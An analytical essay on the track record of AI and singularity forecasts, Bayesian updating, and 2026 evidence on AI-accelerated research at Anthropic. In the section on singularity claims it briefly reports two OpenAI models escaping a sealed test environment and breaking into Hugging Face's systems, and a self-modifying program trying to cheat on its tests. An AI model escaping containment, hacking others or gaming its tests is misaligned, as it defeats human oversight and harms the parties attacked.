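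Moravec's hardware forecast has done well. He put the brain's power at about 100 trillion operations a second, and the best consumer graphics cards came close to that in the early 2020s. He also expected that by 2010 person-sized robots, with minds something like a lizard's, would be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish. Shops were selling robot vacuum cleaners by then, but nothing like the machines he described. The forecasts of Moore and Clarke show the same gap between predicting a quantity and predicting its uses.

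In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave two slightly different deadlines. In the abstract, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", or by 2023, but he also gave a range of calendar years that ends in 2030. The range is more exact, so it is fairer to judge his prediction by it.

Vinge also described what people would see if a singularity was not on its way. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design, and the world would be left with very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up". Chip clock speeds did stop rising in the mid-2000s, but the cause was heat, and manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by putting more processors on each chip. In 2010 Vinge judged that hardware was still on Moravec's schedule. The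 levelling off he had described therefore did not happen, which is mild evidence in his favour.

Kurzweil has not changed either of his dates. He predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge converses in writing with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and the rules of the bet give each judge two hours with each candidate. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time after five-minute conversations. A five-minute test is much easier to pass than a two-hour one, so this result doesn't settle the bet, but Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks much better than his overall hit rate would suggest.

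### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to use a collection of predictions in place of famous examples. Two researchers had searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala expected the dates to be poor before they looked at them, because experts tend to judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right, and people predicting human-level AI get no such feedback.

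Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median expert's answer where a source reported several. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to guess at the meaning of some phrases, such as "within thirty years", which could be a range with a midpoint fifteen years away or an end date.

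Armstrong and Sotala used the predicted years to test two popular explanations for bad AI forecasts. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and the law failed because only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death. The second explanation is that forecasters always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their careers. The data fit this explanation better. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34 per cent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39 per cent).

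Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing, because expert and non-expert predictions were similar. People repeated this conclusion for years, but it rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on somebody's expert intuition rather than a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction, attributed the error to a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data, and pointed out that Grace could find it only because they had published the spreadsheet.

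Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what the forecasters actually did:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although some contain only a few people. This difference does not show that the experts predicted well. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose it as a career, so the optimism in the top row may be the reason those researchers entered the field rather than a result of what they learned there. Nobody could compare the groups' accuracy either, because none of the predicted machines had been built by 2012.

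Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, and they suggested that recent forecasters might be repeating old errors. I think the comparison is weak evidence for this, because a prediction could be among the 15 only if its date had passed by 2012. That excluded, for example, a 1990 prediction that AI would take fifty years. The failed predictions therefore had to be mostly short-range, whatever biases the forecasters had.

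### Later checks of the same data

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection. AI Impacts removed duplicates, surveys entered as single predictions, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions, leaving 65 in total. It found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted time until AI, which is further evidence against the Maes-Garreau law.

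The founders of AI were probably more optimistic than later forecasters. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability of this would be $0.5^6$, or 1.6 per cent. The remaining predictions were spread over the following decades in much the same way whether they were made before or after 2000. Their typical wait stayed about the same, so the predicted dates moved later as time passed, much as jokes about AI suggest. But most of the forecasters wrote within twenty years of one another, so the data could hardly have shown a large change in the wait.

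People who volunteer predictions in public also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar groups. About half of the surveys gave dates that were clearly later, by as much as 23 years, and the others roughly matched the statements. The typical difference was around a decade. One would expect this if people with exciting views are keener to publish them, and it means that a collection of famous predictions will exaggerate how soon the field as a whole expected AI.

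Muehlhauser also distrusts the collection because about 70 per cent of its 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews that one man conducted in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who searched for the forecasts worked for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded. Muehlhauser thinks they might have found a rather different set of predictions if they had known more people in machine learning.

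### "Always twenty years away"

The field's founders predicted dates that were too early, and Good and Moravec moved theirs later as time passed. A sceptic's conclusion from this record should depend on what else would have produced it.

Suppose a forecaster believes that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and that the chance is about 3.4 per cent. The median wait is then 20 years. If AI has not arrived after 20 years, the median wait is still 20 years, because nothing about the yearly chance has changed. "Always twenty years away" is therefore a consistent belief and need not be a sign of bad faith. But a person who holds it for long enough runs into trouble. The chance of seeing no AI in 60 years would be

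$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{60/20}=\tfrac18,$$

or 12.5 per cent.

Suppose that in 1957 someone gave equal probabilities to three views: the forecaster's, the view that human-level AI will come but needs at least a century, and the view that it is impossible. Sixty years without human-level AI had a 12.5 per cent chance under the first view and were certain under the other two. By 2017 the probability of the forecaster's view would have fallen from 33 per cent to about 6, and that of each of the others would have risen to 47. The record is therefore evidence against the view that AI would come soon, but it does not change the relative probability of the other two views.

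Simon and Newell were right that a computer would become chess champion, but it took four times as long as they predicted. A sceptic may reasonably correct for this bias in timing by stretching other forecasts in the same way. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of a singularity in forty years, multiplied by four, gives 2165. That figure shouldn't be taken seriously, since it rests on one case, but this is the right way to use predictions that came too early, because it moves the forecast later without ruling out the event.

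An enthusiast can also reply that the yearly chance of success was tiny in 1960 and is larger now because computers are billions of times more powerful. That may well be true, but it is a claim about causes and she has to argue for it, since Minsky could have said something similar in 1967.

### When sceptics made the forecasts

The most effective early critic of AI was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but was impressed. He considers its criticisms of 1960s programs largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and found that AI researchers had mostly ignored or misdescribed them. Armstrong and Sotala also credited Dreyfus with a good deal of insight in their follow-up on five famous predictions, announced in MIRI's *New Paper* (2014). But Dreyfus, much as Rutherford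 did with atomic energy, claimed more than his argument supported. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument applied only to computers programmed with explicit rules, and some of those statements, read literally, are false today.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of machine, whose components would work in groups and have no easily described individual functions. This description fits fairly well the neural networks that now do both tasks. Shannon thought such a machine would be very hard to invent. In 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from that line of research for a decade or two, and spectacular results ultimately took nearly five decades.

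Other sceptics have made worse predictions. Douglas Hofstadter, one of the doubters whom *IEEE Spectrum* consulted in 2008, speculated in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. In a 2023 interview Hofstadter said he had always thought machines could rival people in principle, but that the goal had seemed too distant to worry about. Successive programs for chess, Go, translation and conversation had undermined this belief, which he described as a traumatic experience. One person's change of mind proves little about machines, but Hofstadter's carries some weight because he had spent his career arguing that thought was much harder to mechanise than his colleagues supposed.

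Pinker has conceded less. In a 2022 exchange on Scott Aaronson's blog, he argued that most definitions of artificial general intelligence are either circular or mystical, because they assume a single power called intelligence that a machine could have without limit. The next year, after ChatGPT appeared, he told the *Harvard Gazette* that he, like most people, would not have guessed that a program trained on statistical patterns in text could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump. He was admitting that he had underestimated AI in at least one respect, but this doesn't weaken his argument about general intelligence, which was never a dated forecast and which no particular program can refute.

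These misses are hand-picked, like the founders' misses, so they can't show which side errs more often. Forecasts collected before the results were known are better evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. More recently, the institute reported that AI systems had reached 33 per cent on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, after experts had forecast 14 per cent.

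Both forecasts underestimated progress, whereas Simon overestimated it. However, benchmarks consist of problems with checkable answers, and companies train their systems to do well on such problems, so a surprising score may not mean an equally surprising gain in useful work. An event with a probability of 8.6 per cent should also happen about once in twelve times, so its occurrence does not by itself show that the forecast was wrong. Still, a sceptic who says that AI forecasts are always too optimistic has to explain why well-informed people underestimated progress in forecasts with specific dates and numbers.

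### Three mixed records

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He grades them every New Year's Day and plans to continue until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than". He predicted, for example, that Americans would not be able to buy a flying car before 2036 and that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and has counted large language models as fulfilling that prediction.

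His discipline is admirable and his record is good so far, but the form of his predictions helps him. "Not before 2048" can only be proved wrong before 2048, and it looks correct every year until the event happens. "By 2045" likewise cannot look wrong until 2045. Comparing a sceptic's running score with an enthusiast's therefore favours the sceptic until those dates arrive.

In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. Its authors later graded their predictions for 2025 and published the finding that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described. If that ratio held, the events they described for the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. The scenario clearly overestimated the speed of progress, but by much less than Simon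 did.

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for a general AI moved earlier by decades between 2020 and the start of 2025, then later by about two years during 2025. Some commentators took the move to a later date as a sign that the excitement was passing. We should hope to see forecasts move in both directions as people respond to evidence, because if everyone could tell in advance that a date was going to slip, they should already have moved it.

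### Claims that a singularity has begun

Since the start of 2026, several people who run technology companies have said that the singularity has begun. In January Elon Musk posted "We have entered the Singularity". He was replying to David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had written that he had done more coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. On 25 July Sam Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", adding that he expected it to be "hugely positive". Musk repeated his claim that month. In August Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, dated the singularity to 1 January. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun in 2026. In May he had still been using fiction to imagine what a good singularity might be like (Clark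 2026, *Import AI 458*).

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has been more cautious. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him saying that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". This implies that the singularity is still ahead, so it is a forecast, although it has no date.

These speakers do not all mean what Good or Vinge meant. Musk's remark was about how quickly a person can now write software with an AI's help. Altman's singularity is part of a single exponential curve, which looks the same from everywhere on it, because

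$$e^{k(t+s)}=e^{ks}\,e^{kt},$$

so moving along it by $s$ years only multiplies everything by a constant. Nothing on such a curve marks 2026 as the start of a singularity any more than 1996. Altman had already written in June 2025 that humanity was past the "event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. Kahn (2025) thought he might be right, but doubted that the singularity would be as gentle as Altman promised, citing an experimental self-modifying program that had tried to cheat on its tests.

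These claims are not entirely new. An earlier forum post, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, argued that a "slow rolling singularity" had begun some time between AlphaGo's victories in the mid-2010s and a 2022 paper on how to train language models efficiently, though its full effects might take until the end of the century. One commenter replied that there was no singularity. Another suggested the more useful test of whether AI still needed human researchers to improve, which it plainly did at that time.

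Critics answered Altman within days. His remark followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, describe the break-in and reject his claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports an expert's view that the incident does not prove the claim. That seems right. The break-in shows that the models were good at hacking and that OpenAI had not contained them, but a system could hack well and escape containment without being able to design a better version of itself.

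In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, objects to the idea that the singularity will have an arrival date. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that machines have advanced much further on some than on others. He doubts that later generations will pick out any single moment as the singularity. He considers Hassabis's term "foothills" safer, and notes that Musk had promised artificial general intelligence by 2025.

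A forecast should be judged by the definition the forecaster gave when he made it. Otherwise any date can be met by redefining the term to fit whatever has happened by then. If Altman is right by his own looser definition, with four years left in Vinge's window, that would not make Vinge right, because Vinge's definition required superhuman minds, not just fast progress. The same rule applies to critics such as Marcus, who has said that if such a moment ever comes, it will not be in this decade. His forecast can be checked at almost the same time as Vinge's.

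## What evidence about self-improving AI adds to the record

The fourth premise of the track-record argument is that no other evidence about a singularity changes the result. Without this premise, the base rate is only a starting point, because it leaves out whatever is particular to the new case, such as how much AI systems already speed up AI research. Someone who has that evidence has to combine it with the base rate.

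### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule tells her how. With $S$ for "a singularity will happen" and $E$ for the new evidence,

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(\text{not }S\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not }S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid \text{not }S)}.$$

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose some evidence is three times as probable if a singularity is coming as if one is not. A person who starts at 20 per cent has odds of 1:4, and the evidence raises them to 3:4, or about 43 per cent. Evidence against a singularity, with a ratio of one third, would instead lower the original odds to 1:12, or about 8 per cent.

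| Starting probability | After evidence with a ratio of 3 | After evidence with a ratio of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 2% |
| 20% | 43% | 8% |
| 45% | 71% | 21% |

The ratio of 3 is made up, and none of these figures estimates how likely a singularity is. They show that the starting point still matters a great deal after one piece of evidence. A sceptic who relies on the fourth premise is in effect claiming that everything known about AI has a combined likelihood ratio of about 1, which could be true but can't be established without examining the evidence.

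Two independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 9, but ten news stories about the same measurement count as only one piece of evidence.

### The threshold for a self-feeding process

The most relevant evidence concerns Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the amount they can do rises in proportion to their capability. If doubling the research effort more than doubles capability, each round of improvement is bigger than the last and growth accelerates, but if it less than doubles capability, the rounds get smaller and growth fades.

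The table below compares two cases. In both, someone outside the system doubles the effort once, and after that each round's gain in capability produces the next round's gain in effort. Capability is proportional to effort to the power 1.2 in one case and 0.8 in the other.

| Round | Accelerating: effort | Accelerating: capability | Fading: effort | Fading: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2.00 | × 2.30 | × 2.00 | × 1.74 |
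| 2 | × 2.30 | × 2.71 | × 1.74 | × 1.56 |
| 3 | × 2.71 | × 3.31 | × 1.56 | × 1.43 |
| **All three** | | **× 20.6** | | **× 3.9** |

A process that fades can still produce large gains first. If the fading case continued forever, capability would level off at 16 times its starting level.

Real AI research also needs people, computing power and data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore split the process into three links. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates on its own if

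$$r\times e\times c>1.$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, the long-run percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort. An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same capability with less training computation. $e$ is the percentage rise in research effort from 1 per cent more capability, and $c$ is the percentage rise in capability from 1 per cent more efficiency. If $r$ were 1.5, $e$ were 0.5 and $c$ were 1, the product would be 0.75 and growth would fade, even though $r$ is above 1.

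The condition holds the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute fixed, so a company that progresses faster because it hired more people or bought more chips has not met it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even full automation might not meet it, because new ideas could become too hard to find.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number to express a similar threshold, analogous to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. In its model, more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and rising difficulty can end a period of self-amplification. Companies that share improvements can also cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone.

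In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which nobody has achieved, so it doesn't show how close current AI development is to the threshold for explosive growth.

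### Thorstad on growth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough sceptical case about the mechanism. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

Thorstad first argues that a claim of such fast and sustained growth has a low prior probability, so it needs strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, a person who starts at 1 per cent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds. Thorstad uses world population to show why long periods of accelerating growth deserve a low prior. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to past population growth and found that it reached infinity in 2026. The world's population in 2026 is a little over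 eight billion.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easily caught fish go first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The research productivity of the semiconductor industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Machines might be better researchers than people, but they too would have only the harder ideas left to find.

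The semiconductor example supports his argument less than the drug example does. Despite the fall in productivity, chip makers kept up exponential growth for those 43 years by adding researchers and money. No industry can keep adding researchers forever, because people take decades to raise and train. In an intelligence explosion, however, machines would be the additional researchers. Diminishing returns are therefore certain to slow the process, but whether they stop it depends on the size of $r\times e\times c$.

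He also expects bottlenecks. If a share $p$ of the work can go $s$ times faster and the rest can't, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If nine tenths of the work becomes almost instant, the whole job is only about ten times as fast. Some of the remaining tenth is likely to be physical work, such as mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity.

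### Processing power and the complexity brake

In 2008 Pinker wrote that sheer processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Thorstad offers figures that support this remark. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also reports that exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

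Whether a gain is linear depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, had been doubling about every seven months. Neither chess ratings nor task length measures intelligence itself, so neither settles whether intelligence grows exponentially.

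Pinker's remark is a good objection to inferring superhuman minds from a hardware trend alone, as Kurzweil's critics accuse him of doing. It is a weaker objection to I. J. Good's argument, in which machines would improve their own design as well as run faster.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves also criticised Kurzweil's forecast in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They described a "complexity brake", in which scientists find a natural system such as the brain more complicated as they learn more about it, and need more specialised knowledge for each further step. Understanding would therefore slow down just when Kurzweil's forecast required it to speed up. Allen and Greaves thought programmers would need a scientific account of human thought before they could write software to match it.

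Language models have weakened that last step, because engineers built them without such an account. But the brake could also apply to AI research itself. If each generation of models is harder to understand and improve than the one before, progress slows for the reason Thorstad gives, however well scientists understand the brain.

### Chalmers's argument and the replies

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers set out the best-known philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion. He argued that people would build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that they or the machine would then extend the same methods to build a more intelligent one. That machine would build a better one still, and so on, until the result was as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. This would happen provided that nothing, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, prevented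 it.

The repeated step relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. As Thorstad reports it, the thesis is that every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, the 49th is over a hundred times as capable as the original. If the gains instead shrink by a tenth each time, from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, then 8.1 per cent and so on, no generation ever reaches 2.7 times the original's capability.

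Chalmers's evidence for proportionality was that small differences between people can have large effects. He wrote that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his case can't show that the returns would persist through many later generations. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer.

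Both replies seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support, but they don't show that it is false or that the gains would shrink quickly. Thorstad says the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is a stronger claim than his arguments justify. He establishes only that the hypothesis's defenders have not yet shown that fast growth would last.

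Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that aims to automate work, objects to treating intelligence as the main driver of change. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Besiroglu still expects explosive economic growth, so a person can reject Good's mechanism and expect enormous change.

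### What researchers measured in 2026

Until recently this argument had almost no data. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part of it. Claude's share of the progress could also be smaller than its share of the work if it got the easier tasks.

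Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in a private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's staff wrote in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

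METR's staff also spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November and largely superseded the August finding. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and that share is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

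The estimate has serious limits, most of which METR names. It depends on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the acceleration clear only when the data include models Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details would help others go faster. He accepted that removing them made the work harder to check, and said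 it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much larger estimate, that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, it would not mean that the company progressed twelve times as fast. By the formula for bottlenecks, a twelvefold speed-up on 55 per cent of the work would only double the overall pace.

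Some researchers at rival companies were unconvinced. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that critics pointed to the lack of public data or to Anthropic's spending on compute, which was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. That spending could matter even if METR is right about training compute, because AI companies use much of their compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

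On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet its threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold. That announcement is partly a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing with the US securities regulator, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on current models.

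### Faster is not the same as self-sustaining

Anthropic's threshold also differs from the returns threshold, which requires the pace to keep rising even with no additional staff or chips. A company whose pace doubles once and then stays at the new level has met only Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic has added both staff and chips, and METR's data cover only about a year since the change.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to measure the returns directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the arrival of coding agents (programs that write and test software with little supervision), the actual gain has been around 9 per cent per point. They think this figure has been rising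 and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The 9 per cent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which people may overstate. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop has 10 to 20 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain itself, compared with about 60 per cent on the figures of Cunningham and colleagues. Naam wrote before METR's November report, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

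Even a loop that crossed the threshold might later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI improves one part of the training process but not another. If each part uses half the computing power, reducing one part's use to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency, and the spurt ends. Acceleration could also be narrow, with AI becoming far better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but not equally better at work whose results are harder to check. METR's estimate can't rule this out because it mostly covers tasks that a computer can check.

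This limits how much anyone should change their mind. One would expect a doubled pace, mostly due to AI, early in an intelligence explosion, but also during a growth spurt that ends in a year or two, so its likelihood ratio is probably above 1 but not very large. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding, and Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. Better evidence would be a pace that kept rising while staff and computing power stayed level, or a return that rose from 9 per cent to above 15 per cent. A falling return should lower the probability of a singularity.

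All of this depends on how AI research works. Thorstad's case for diminishing returns would be equally strong if the forecasts of flying cars had come true, and Chalmers's argument would have the same gap.
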